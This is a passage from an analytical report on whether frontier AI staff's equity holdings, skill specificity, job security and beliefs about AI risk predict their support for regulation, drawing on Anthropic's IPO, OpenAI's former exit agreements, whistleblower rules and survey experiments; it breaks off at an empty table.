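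Staff at an unlisted company cannot easily sell their vested shares because the shares do not trade on a public market. Companies therefore arrange occasional tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. After a stock market listing, anyone can buy the shares, but staff usually have to wait before selling. This waiting period, called a lock-up, stops insiders from selling all at once and pushing down the price (Financial Express, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*).

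The table shows how an employee's financial position changes along the way.

| Stage | Does a lower share price cost the employee money? | What does the employee lose by resigning? |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet vested | Yes, through lower future pay | All of it |
| Vested but locked up | Yes | Normally nothing, though unused options may expire |
| Free to sell | Yes, until they sell | Normally nothing, though unused options may expire |
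| Sold | No | Nothing |

An employee with $3 million in unvested shares and a colleague who has just sold $3 million of shares would have very different incentives, even though both received the same pay. A survey that measured only how much equity staff had received would miss the difference.

### Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each, more than three times the price in its April tender offer. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion shares in other awards. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total value of staff holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee.

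The typical employee has much less than $44 million, because early staff own a large part of the total. Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million, about 2,800 more than $10 million, and nearly 600 more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If those estimates are right, the median employee held somewhat more than $10 million. Fore quotes a lower count from CNBC, of 400 or more early hires with at least $100 million.

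Rank is a poor guide to these holdings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, whom CNN interviewed about the listing, said joining early mattered more than being senior. An engineer hired in 2023 could easily own more than a manager hired in 2026. A study of Anthropic staff could therefore separate the effect of shareholdings from that of rank, but it would be hard to separate it from the effect of hiring date.

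Most of the wealth of Anthropic's staff is still in shares. Employees could sell 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results in early 2027. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, fixing the number of shares, the price and the date. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year.

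An employee who sold as much as possible on the first day would still own 90% of their original holding in December 2026. They could not quickly sell the rest if Congress began to debate a bill they feared.

In June, OpenAI confidentially filed papers to list its shares (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), but it has since delayed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*). Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion (Hindustan Times, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*). Until it lists, staff who want to sell their shares depend mainly on sales that the company arranges.

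Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, so their staff can sell vested shares fairly easily. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so a law on frontier AI models would probably change their share prices by a smaller percentage than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If financial exposure to regulation strongly reduced support for it, Google DeepMind's staff should be more supportive than Anthropic's, other things being equal. DeepMind's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at a much lower rate than Anthropic's, but the two companies took different positions on the letter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of owning shares.

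### What a law could do to a $3 million holding

Suppose an employee owns $3 million of their company's shares and expects a proposed law to lower the company's value by 2%. The law would cost them

$3,000,000 × 0.02 = $60,000

on paper, before tax. If they expect the law to burden rivals more than their own company and raise its value by 2%, they would gain $60,000 instead. The size of the holding determines how much money is at stake, but not which side of the debate it favours.

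The sum changes when an employee sells shares or owns shares in several companies. For an employee who starts with $3 million, the table multiplies each holding by the expected change in that company's value, then adds up the results.

| What the employee owns | Expected effect of the law | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million in the employer | Employer falls 2% | −$60,000 |
| $3 million in the employer | Employer rises 2% | +$60,000 |
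| $1 million in the employer and $2 million in cash | Employer falls 2% | −$20,000 |
| $1.5 million each in the employer and a rival | Employer falls 2%, rival rises 2% | $0 |
| $3 million in a fund with 2% of its money in the employer | Employer falls 2%, other shares do not change | −$1,200 |
| $3 million in cash | Employer falls or rises 2% | $0 |

Researchers often move between AI companies, so an employee could realistically hold shares in two. Someone who kept OpenAI shares after moving to Anthropic has less reason to care which company a law favours, but could still lose money from a law that hurt both.

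The amount of money may also matter less than the share of a person's wealth it represents. Losing $60,000 would hurt someone with $3 million more than someone with $30 million. Economists often assume that people care about the percentage change in their wealth rather than the dollar amount. On that assumption, a 2% fall in the company's value would equally hurt two people who each hold 85% of their wealth in it, even if one were ten times richer, because each would lose about 1.7% of their wealth. A survey should therefore ask both how much company stock a person holds and what fraction of their wealth it makes up.

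Staff may also not notice an effect this small. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A holding worth $3 million at the opening price would have lost over $620,000, or about 21%. By early December the shares had recovered to 45% above the listing price, Hindustan Times reports. An employee who calculates carefully should still count the expected $60,000, but most people probably don't follow bills that closely.

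Shareholders could worry more about a power to halt models than about a 2% fall, because a halt might cost the company months of revenue from one product. Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Staff with shares might therefore accept a yearly audit with predictable costs but worry about giving officials a power they could use against one company. If so, shareholdings would be better at predicting which rules staff support than whether they support any.

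The largest shareholders differ on regulation, so wealth in shares alone does not explain their views. According to Fore, each Anthropic founder held about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so a 2% fall would cost each of them about $400 million, though they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to be able to halt dangerous models. Brockman, who also has a large financial interest in his company, helped fund a campaign against state AI laws.

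### Giving shares away does not end the exposure

Staff who plan to give their shares to charity may still care about the share price, because the charity receives less if the price falls before it sells the shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic's share price limits the size of its giving.

The company also matches its employees' gifts. According to *Anthropic IPO windfall*, staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company gives three times as much to their chosen causes. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches it one to one. An early employee with $3 million in vested shares could pledge $1.5 million, and the company would add $4.5 million. If the share price then fell by 2%, the charities would lose $120,000 and the employee would lose $30,000 on the remaining shares. The combined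 loss of $150,000 is larger than the $60,000 the employee would have lost without pledging.

An employee who wants to fund research on AI safety could therefore oppose a law for unselfish reasons, if they thought the lost donations would do more good than the law. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable, so researchers should not treat the promised shares as already given away. Many ordinary staff will be unable to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

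### What happens when ordinary people receive investments

People who choose to buy shares may already have different politics from people who don't, so the best evidence comes from studies in which people received investments they hadn't chosen to buy.

The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo ran the best-known experiment, which they describe in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they recruited 1,345 likely voters. They gave a randomly chosen group Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, worth roughly $50 to $100, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. A control group received no assets. Because the assets were assigned randomly, they probably caused any later differences in voting between the groups.

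People with assets were roughly four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process. Narrow self-interest cannot explain this, because one vote has almost no chance of changing the value of a $100 investment. Jha and Shayo found that participants had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions for peace. They seem to have learned about the economic costs of a policy by following the market.

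In a later experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people money to invest over six weeks. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), they report that investing in stocks moved participants to the right on personal responsibility, equality and economic policy. They think the participants grew more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2016), Markku Kaustia, Samuli Knüpfer and Sami Torstila estimated how share ownership affects voting by studying member-owned companies in Finland that converted into ordinary companies with shareholders. Members received shares without having decided to invest, and the study found that owning them increased support for right-of-centre parties. This is more realistic than the experiments because it covers people who kept or sold shares in ordinary life. But the companies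 did not convert at random, so the estimate is reliable only if the people and places affected would otherwise have voted like the rest.

The English and Finnish results suggest that owning shares makes people friendlier to business, which could reduce support for regulation. But share ownership could also increase support. In the Israeli study, participants became keener to avoid a conflict that threatened the whole economy. AI company staff who see a disaster as the biggest threat to their shares might likewise favour rules that make one less likely.

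Neither prediction carries over easily to AI companies. Participants in the experiments received small sums and learned about markets that many had ignored. An Anthropic engineer already knows the company well and follows its fortunes, so they probably learn less from owning shares. But the engineer may have most of their wealth in the company, which gives them a personal financial motive that participants with $100 hardly had. A law could affect that wealth more than anything these studies measured, and nobody can reliably extrapolate the results from $100 holdings to holdings of $10 million.

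The studies also measured votes and general political attitudes. A person could become somewhat more right-wing after receiving shares and still think that companies should have to report a dangerous AI system. None of the studies looked at people whose shares, salary and friendships all came from the same employer, so at an AI company, an apparent effect of shares could easily be an effect of working there.

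### When shares were a reason to keep quiet

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI's old exit agreement threatened departing staff with the loss of earned shares if they criticised the company, and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from its tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could hardly sell.

These terms gave people with shares a much stronger reason to stay silent than regulation's likely effect on the share price does. If the employee with $3 million in shares speaks out for a bill that would lower the company's value by 2%, and this raises the bill's chances by one in a thousand, the expected loss through the share price is $60. Under OpenAI's terms, public criticism could have put the entire $3 million at risk, 50,000 times as much. A former employee could fully support regulation and still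 stay silent to protect their shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. Press accounts valued the shares he risked losing at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not cancel vested equity and released former staff from such agreements. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his shares, but when he refused to sign, he had good reason to expect to lose them.

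He later urged California to enact SB 1047, so he was both willing to give up shares and supportive of a specific binding law. His case also suggests that the number of former employees who spoke up before May 2024 is a poor measure of how many were worried, since some had presumably signed the agreement and could not even explain why they were silent. Kokotajlo and others may have written their letters that summer partly because OpenAI had just withdrawn its threat.

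### A researcher who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said the money had barely affected his decision. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a widely read post, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

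Leaving early made his warning more credible. Some critics dismiss talk of extinction as a way to make AI look powerful and raise the companies' value, but Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post criticised OpenAI too, so any effect on their value was probably negative.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about regulation. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he asked for more coordination between AI companies and suggested that a temporary pause on making models more capable might be necessary. Companies could do either without a law, although he may also want one.

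Coxon and Kokotajlo show that some staff will put a lot of money at risk because of their beliefs. They cannot show how the typical employee with shares thinks, because both became well known for acting against their financial interests. If 100 employees favoured a law, but 97 kept quiet to protect their shares and three resigned and spoke out, someone who heard only from those three would wrongly conclude that shares make no difference.

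Both men also probably differ from their colleagues in how much they value the money. Coxon has pledged to give away at least 10% of his income, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), which says that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have made the same pledge. That is a small number compared with a workforce of 5,300. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years also has less reason to wait for shares that vest over four years. At 27, with experience at two leading AI companies, Coxon could also expect to earn well elsewhere.

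Employees who share these fears but stay are a useful comparison with those who quit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% unless there was stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without those measures.

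Hubinger and Williams probably own shares in their employers, and if so, that did not stop them from speaking in public. Both apparently also think regulation could make people safer, though neither named a bill. But two outspoken safety researchers are a poor sample of staff who own shares, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues privately agree.

### Enough money to speak or leave

Shares can also make staff more likely to support regulation publicly, because those who have sold some depend less on their next pay cheque. If an Anthropic employee had $3 million in shares at the listing and the price stayed the same, they could sell $300,000 on the first day and another $1.05 million after the company's first results. Even after tax, that would cover most families' living costs for several years, which would make being dismissed or resigning less frightening.

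Before the shares vest, the same pay has the opposite effect. Benson told CNN that very few staff had left Anthropic and that they understood what they could lose by leaving. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares. This fits with people finding it easier to leave once their shares have vested, but these researchers had also had more time to become unhappy with their employer.

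Selling shares also gives staff money to spend on politics. A few OpenAI and Anthropic researchers have each given hundreds of thousands of dollars to groups that want stricter AI rules, which most people would struggle to afford from a salary. It is not known whether this money came from share sales. Transformer's count of donations from Anthropic staff ends in October, before the listing, so it cannot show whether newly rich employees now give more to these groups.

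Wealth helps people act on opinions they already have. An employee who thinks regulation would help China overtake the United States can also use money from shares to donate or resign, and the Brockmans' $25 million shows how much one rich opponent of state AI laws can contribute. More wealth should therefore lead to more public support for regulation from a company's staff if most of them privately favour it, and less if most oppose it.

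The sales planned for early 2027 could help separate these effects. Researchers could survey Anthropic staff anonymously before they can sell the next 35% of their shares, then survey the same people afterwards. If owning shares makes staff oppose regulation, the people who sell the most should become more supportive in their anonymous answers. If selling mainly makes staff more independent, their anonymous answers should barely change, but more of them should sign letters, donate or resign. Staff choose how much to sell, and those who worry most about AI or expect strict laws may sell first, which could bias the comparison. Asking about their beliefs in the first survey would help correct for this.

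## Do scarce skills and secure jobs make support more likely?

A rule can change the value of an employee's job as well as their shares. An employee's skills affect how much they would gain or lose from the rule and how easily they could find other work if they angered their employer. Surveys of frontier AI staff have not tested these links. Studies of other workers suggest that people tend to oppose rules that threaten their own industry, and that news of AI threatening jobs only slightly increases their support for regulating AI.

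### What a rule does to the value of a skill

Some staff know how to train a model on tens of thousands of chips without the process failing. Few companies need that skill, so a rule that shrank frontier development would leave fewer employers competing for these people. The skill is highly specific, meaning it would lose much of its value outside the company or industry.

A payroll engineer, a lawyer or a salesperson at an AI company could work at a bank instead. A strict AI rule would barely change what they can earn, so they have little financial reason to favour or oppose it. They also risk less by disagreeing with their employer, because they could find work elsewhere.

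Staff who test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or prepare them for audits could gain from a rule. Illinois's yearly audits, for example, will need people who understand frontier models. But there may not be many such jobs. If ten developers each needed ten outside auditors, that would create 100 jobs in an industry that employs tens of thousands of people. Compliance work inside the companies would add more.

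| Main skill | Likely effect of a strict rule on its value | Prediction | Evidence from AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Falls | Less private support | No survey, though some people in these jobs signed "Pacing the Frontier" |
| General engineering, law or sales | Little change | Cheaper dissent, no clear effect on private views | Some staff have resigned in protest, but nobody has compared them by skill |
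| Safety testing, security or audit | Rises | More private support | Some safety staff have signed letters, but nobody knows what share of them did |

Many safety staff were already worried about AI when they chose the work, so security engineers would be a better test of whether career interests affect support for regulation. Mandatory security standards would raise demand for their skills too, but many of them could have taken the job without a strong view on AI. Asking staff about several rules would also help. A model tester who cares mainly about their career should prefer mandatory audits to a power to halt development, because a long halt would leave fewer new models to test.

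### Insurance for skills that do not travel

The best-known theory linking skills to political preferences is about the welfare state. *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences* (Iversen and Soskice, 2001) argues that people with specific skills want more social protection because losing their job would cost them more.

In their model, a worker can be in a job that uses all their skills, in a job that uses only their general skills, or unemployed. General skills alone earn g, and general and specific skills together earn s × g, where s is larger for people whose skills are more specific. The government taxes wages and pays everyone the same amount, R. The worker wants the R that makes expected satisfaction as high as possible:

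V = α × u(sg) + β × u(g) + γ × u(R).

Here α, β and γ are the probabilities of the three situations, and u is the satisfaction a person gets from their income after tax, including the government payment. Among people with the same expected income, those with more specific skills want a higher R, provided they dislike risk at all.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose one engineer earns $200,000 in any job. Another earns $300,000 where their specific skills are useful and $100,000 elsewhere, and expects to spend half their career in each kind of job. The government takes 5% of everyone's pay and gives each person $10,000 back. The first engineer still has $200,000. The second has $295,000 in a good year and $105,000 in a bad one. Their average income is unchanged, but it varies less, so they should prefer the scheme if they dislike risk. (The example ignores unemployment and the possibility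 that people work less when taxes rise.)

Iversen and Soskice tested the theory with surveys from 11 democracies in 1996 and 1997. People whose skills were one standard deviation more specific supported social spending more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Higher income went with less support, by about the same amount. These are correlations, and the researchers had to estimate skill specificity, mostly from people's occupations.

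How this theory applies to AI staff depends on what they think threatens their skills. If they think AI will make their skills worthless, a rule that slows AI would work a little like insurance, and those with specific skills should favour it. If they think the rule would make their skills worthless, they should oppose it unless it comes with compensation. One of the four spending questions in the surveys was whether governments should support declining industries to protect jobs. Someone who wants such support for their own industry would presumably not want the government to restrict that industry.

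The theory also assumes that the possible loss of income matters to people, and many frontier AI staff are already rich. Suppose a researcher earns $700,000 a year but could earn only $250,000 outside frontier AI. If a rule raised their chance of having to leave the field by two percentage points, it would cost them an expected

0.02 × ($700,000 − $250,000) = $9,000

for each year they spent on the lower pay, or $90,000 over ten years. If the same researcher owned $10 million of the company's shares, a 2% fall in the share price would cost them $200,000. For staff with large holdings, then, skills may matter less than shares. For a new hire with nothing vested, they could matter more.

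How easily an employer can replace someone matters too. *Specificity versus replaceability* (Emmenegger, 2009) compares Iversen and Soskice's theory with an account by the sociologist John Goldthorpe that focuses on replaceability. At an AI company, someone can easily have specific skills and be hard to replace. For example, an engineer who maintains unusual in-house training software may have skills that nobody else needs and be very hard to replace. That engineer would have a lot to lose from a rule that shrinks the company, but little reason to fear being fired for supporting it.

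Scarce skills protect staff much better against retaliation by their employer than against job losses caused by a strict law. A researcher who is fired can quickly find another job if several rival companies want to hire them. But if a law shrank all frontier companies at once, those rivals would be hiring fewer people too. Iversen and Soskice used a survey question about how easily people thought they could find an acceptable job. A survey of AI staff should ask that question twice, once about other frontier companies and once about work elsewhere.

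### Wanting a rule and daring to back it

Job security can affect both whether staff support a law and whether they say so. Employees may oppose a rule because they expect to lose their jobs if it passes, or support it but keep quiet because they expect their manager to fire them for speaking up. Employees in either position might not sign a letter supporting the rule, so researchers cannot tell from the list of signatories who opposes it and who is keeping quiet.

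Suppose two employees each earn $700,000 a year and think that signing a letter supporting a binding rule carries a 1% risk of dismissal. One would need three months to find an equally good job, so dismissal would cost $175,000 in lost pay, and the expected cost of signing is $1,750. The other would have to take a job paying $250,000 a year for three years, so dismissal would cost $1.35 million, and the expected cost is $13,500. Even if both privately support the rule equally, the first is more likely to sign.

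Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), US technology companies routinely write this into contracts. A company's internal promise not to retaliate may therefore be impossible to enforce in court. California law forbids employers from threatening dismissal to control their employees' political activity, which may protect people who sign a letter about a bill. But a dismissed employee would have to prove that signing the letter was the reason, and someone who missed a promotion would find that even harder.

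Foreign staff can have more to lose. An H-1B visa, the main US work visa for skilled graduates, requires an employer as sponsor. People who lose their job generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A famous researcher would probably find a new sponsor easily, but a junior engineer might not. Dismissal can also set back an employer-sponsored application for permanent residence. Visa holders may therefore sign open letters less often than citizens who hold the same views. They also cannot donate to federal campaigns, so letters and donations probably both undercount their support. Nobody seems to have checked this, and the published lists of signers do not give visa status.

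### Protection for warnings, not for opinions

California's SB 53 protects staff who report dangers or violations, including to outside authorities, but not staff who only give an opinion about a bill. It forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, update whistleblowers monthly during an investigation and notify employees of their rights every year.

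Some of these protections may also depend on a person's role. SB 53 refers to "covered employees", who are responsible for addressing critical safety risks. OpenAI's policy does not limit who can use its anonymous channel for these concerns, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company considers all employees covered. If another company read the law more narrowly, a model tester would have clear protection and a salesperson might have none. Safety staff could then speak up more often than sales staff even if both groups were equally worried.

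Outside California, whistleblower laws may not cover some safety concerns. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill that gap, but Congress had not enacted it when AIWI reviewed the rules in January 2026. Existing federal laws can be narrow. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act protects people from retaliation for reporting violations of financial law, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it does not cover someone who reports only inside the company and not to the financial regulator.

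Company whistleblowing policies add to legal protections but give staff little extra certainty. OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its policy, in October 2024, and has since expanded it from three pages to 13. The policy now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern and promises to acknowledge reports within two working days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, the company also follows up 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, but found no binding language that would make the promises against retaliation enforceable beyond existing legal requirements. By January 2026, Anthropic had published a narrower policy on breaches of its own safety framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none.

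AIWI warns staff that reporting internally can be risky. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally first and all 100 face the same risk of retaliation, those 95 will make up about 95% of the cases.

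Whistleblowers at technology companies have had mixed outcomes. AIWI has published 22 case studies, six with named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous. Shane Jones, who publicly criticised Microsoft's image generator in 2024, still works there, and others have founded nonprofits. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after raising safety problems at Tesla. The anonymous cases include an allegation that OpenAI built a tool to trace leaks by searching for staff who had access to the leaked information. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of these accounts. It chose the 22 from more than 70 cases it had found, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often whistleblowers suffer.

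Leaking a document is riskier than signing a letter, and someone who fears being caught leaking may still back a bill. The best evidence that fear affects public support among AI staff is that many signers have withheld their names. It is unknown whether signers with weaker job prospects were more likely to withhold theirs.

### When people learn that AI threatens jobs

Experiments on ordinary workers can show whether a threat to someone's job changes their view of AI rules. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) told people how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. The researchers expected this information to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work described. Opinions moved only modestly on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly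 to the information about AI.

Frontier AI staff know far more about technology than almost anyone in a general survey, so they might react strongly to a threat to their own work. But they have already heard most of the relevant news, so a survey experiment that told Anthropic engineers that AI can write code would probably not change their views.

Workers might be persuaded more by seeing AI do their own work than by reading about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an unpublished experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The study is the closest available parallel to a researcher watching a model run their experiments.

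Battiston and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own in late 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. Reading a fictional politician's warning about worse working conditions and fewer jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic message lowered it by 2.6 points. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. The petitions ranged from protecting workers to promoting AI, so signing one did not necessarily mean supporting restrictions.

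One experiment seems at first to show that concern for society matters more than self-interest. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023 and gave them three short work tasks, such as improving an email. They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Using it did not make people more afraid for their own jobs, but it made them more supportive of social policy, most clearly of government help with retraining. The researchers concluded that people who expected to benefit from AI wanted to help those who might lose from it.

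That result does not carry over to regulating AI. The people who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Concern for others may have made them want to help workers without restricting the technology, but the researchers inferred this concern from the pattern of answers and did not test it directly. If AI staff reacted the same way, daily use of a helpful model would make them favor retraining schemes more and limits less. They may not, because they work with far more capable systems than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and some have seen those systems misbehave.

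Fear of losing a job also seems to matter more than the risk researchers assign to the occupation. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five EU countries. They asked about six policies, including higher taxes on firms that replace workers with software and more power for unions over new technology. In their preliminary results, objective measures of occupational risk did not predict support for these policies, but people's own sense of risk partly did. A study of AI staff that guessed job security from job titles could therefore miss a real effect, so researchers would do better to ask staff how secure they feel in their jobs.

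Kuo and Gallego also found that arguments about economic growth reduced support for a rule more than arguments about protecting workers raised it. The growth argument was that the rule could make the country less competitive, and AI staff often hear a similar argument about losing to China or to a rival company. Someone could therefore feel insecure at work and still oppose a rule because they think it would do more harm than good.

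### Workers in polluting industries

In these experiments, technology threatened people's jobs, but at a frontier AI company the threat could come from the regulation itself. Workers in polluting industries are in a similar position when governments try to limit emissions.

Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in 2012 whether they supported international cooperation to cut greenhouse gas emissions even if it involved significant costs. Among 4,009 respondents with jobs, those in high-emission industries were about seven percentage points less likely to support it than those in cleaner ones.

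The survey also measured social values through choices about gift vouchers that some respondents would win. People who would give part of a voucher to charity were about ten points more likely to support climate cooperation. So were people who gave more to another winner when that person gave more to them. These differences were about as large in polluting industries as in clean ones. On these figures, a generous worker in a polluting industry would be about three points more likely to support cooperation than an ungenerous worker in a clean one:

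10 − 7 = 3.

If AI staff resembled these workers, those with the most to lose from regulation would be somewhat less likely to support it, but many still would. The gap could be larger for the most exposed workers, because Bechtel and colleagues split the industries into only two groups, so the high-emission group included industries just above the middle as well as the worst polluters. Part of the gap could also arise because people who care deeply about the climate may avoid working for polluters.

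In a second part of the study, respondents chose between hypothetical climate treaties. Workers in high-emission industries reacted more strongly than others to penalties for countries that missed their targets. AI staff whose work a rule would slow might likewise object more to its enforcement than to its aims. They might accept a duty to publish safety plans but oppose large fines or a power to halt models.

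The people who gave more when other winners gave more resemble AI staff who would accept restraint only if rival companies did too. They supported international cooperation more than other people did, but were less willing to spend their own income on reducing emissions when asked without any mention of what others would do. However, workers in high-emission industries cared less than other people about how many countries joined a treaty. If that pattern held at AI companies, the staff with the most to lose would be less persuaded than their colleagues by a promise to bind every competitor.

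The comparison is limited because Bechtel and colleagues asked about an international goal, not a particular law for the respondent's employer. Workers in polluting industries were also unlikely to own millions of dollars in company shares or to have dozens of recruiters offering them other jobs. AI staff might therefore worry less about losing their jobs because of a rule, and more about their shares.

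### If AI takes over the research

Staff have been able to influence AI companies partly because the companies need them, which could change if AI systems do more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

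Frontier AI companies still need people, and Anthropic's workforce has grown quickly. But junior people make up a shrinking share of its technical hires. This could be because AI is doing work that the company once gave to beginners, or because more experienced people have begun to apply.

Automation could plausibly make staff want outside regulation more but make them less willing to ask for it publicly, though this is only a hypothesis. If a company can replace a researcher with more computing power, the researcher's threat to resign loses much of its force. Staff who can no longer influence safety decisions themselves may want a regulator to do so. They may also want AI development to slow down to protect their careers. But they would have fewer other jobs to go to, which would make public dissent riskier. Fewer staff might therefore sign open letters calling for regulation, even if more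 of them privately supported it.

Shares could cancel out part of this effect. If automation raised the company's value by 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares would gain $1 million, more than a year's pay for someone on $700,000, and might be happy to let AI take their job. A recent hire with few shares would gain little to make up for losing the job, so automation should push new staff towards regulation more than early staff.

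AI staff have expressed concern about automated research, both in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in Field and colleagues' interviews, but mostly because of what it could do to the world. The letter did not ask for job protections. No published evidence links frontier staff's fear of being replaced to support for a binding rule.

AI will probably take over some teams' work sooner than others', so companies could test whether fear of replacement increases support for rules. An outside researcher could survey staff anonymously now and again in a year, asking whether they support binding rules, how much of their team's work AI leads, and how easily they could find another job. If fear of replacement does increase support, private support should rise most in the teams that automate fastest, especially among people with few shares. If automation only weakens staff's bargaining power, private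 support should stay the same while fewer people sign letters under their own names.

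## Do beliefs about AI risk and politics predict support better than self-interest?

Beliefs about how dangerous AI is may predict support for regulation better than shareholdings or job type, but nobody seems to have tested this on frontier AI staff. In a large survey of the public, people who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want it regulated, while left–right politics made almost no difference. Trust seemed to matter more for who people wanted to write the rules than for whether they wanted rules at all. Among AI staff, beliefs are hard to separate from self-interest, because people who worry about AI choose different jobs and a job can change what people believe.

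### How a belief can outweigh a shareholding

An employee with $3 million in shares would lose $60,000 if a law cut the company's value by 2%. Suppose this employee thinks the law would also lower their own chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point. When US government agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. On that scale, the lower risk is worth

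0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to the employee, without counting their family or anyone else. A colleague with the same shares who thinks the law would lower the risk by one in a million would value that at only $10. The first should favour the law and the second should oppose it, purely because of what they believe.

Experts' beliefs differ at least this much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If he is right, a law that removed a tenth of the danger would achieve the one-point reduction in the example.

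Employees who fear AI may still oppose a law because they trust their company to handle the danger, expect officials to make it worse, or dislike government intervention in general.

### What predicts support among the public

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. The researchers then used linear regression to estimate how much support varied with each characteristic when the others, including country, were held constant.

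| Group | Compared with | Difference in support, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
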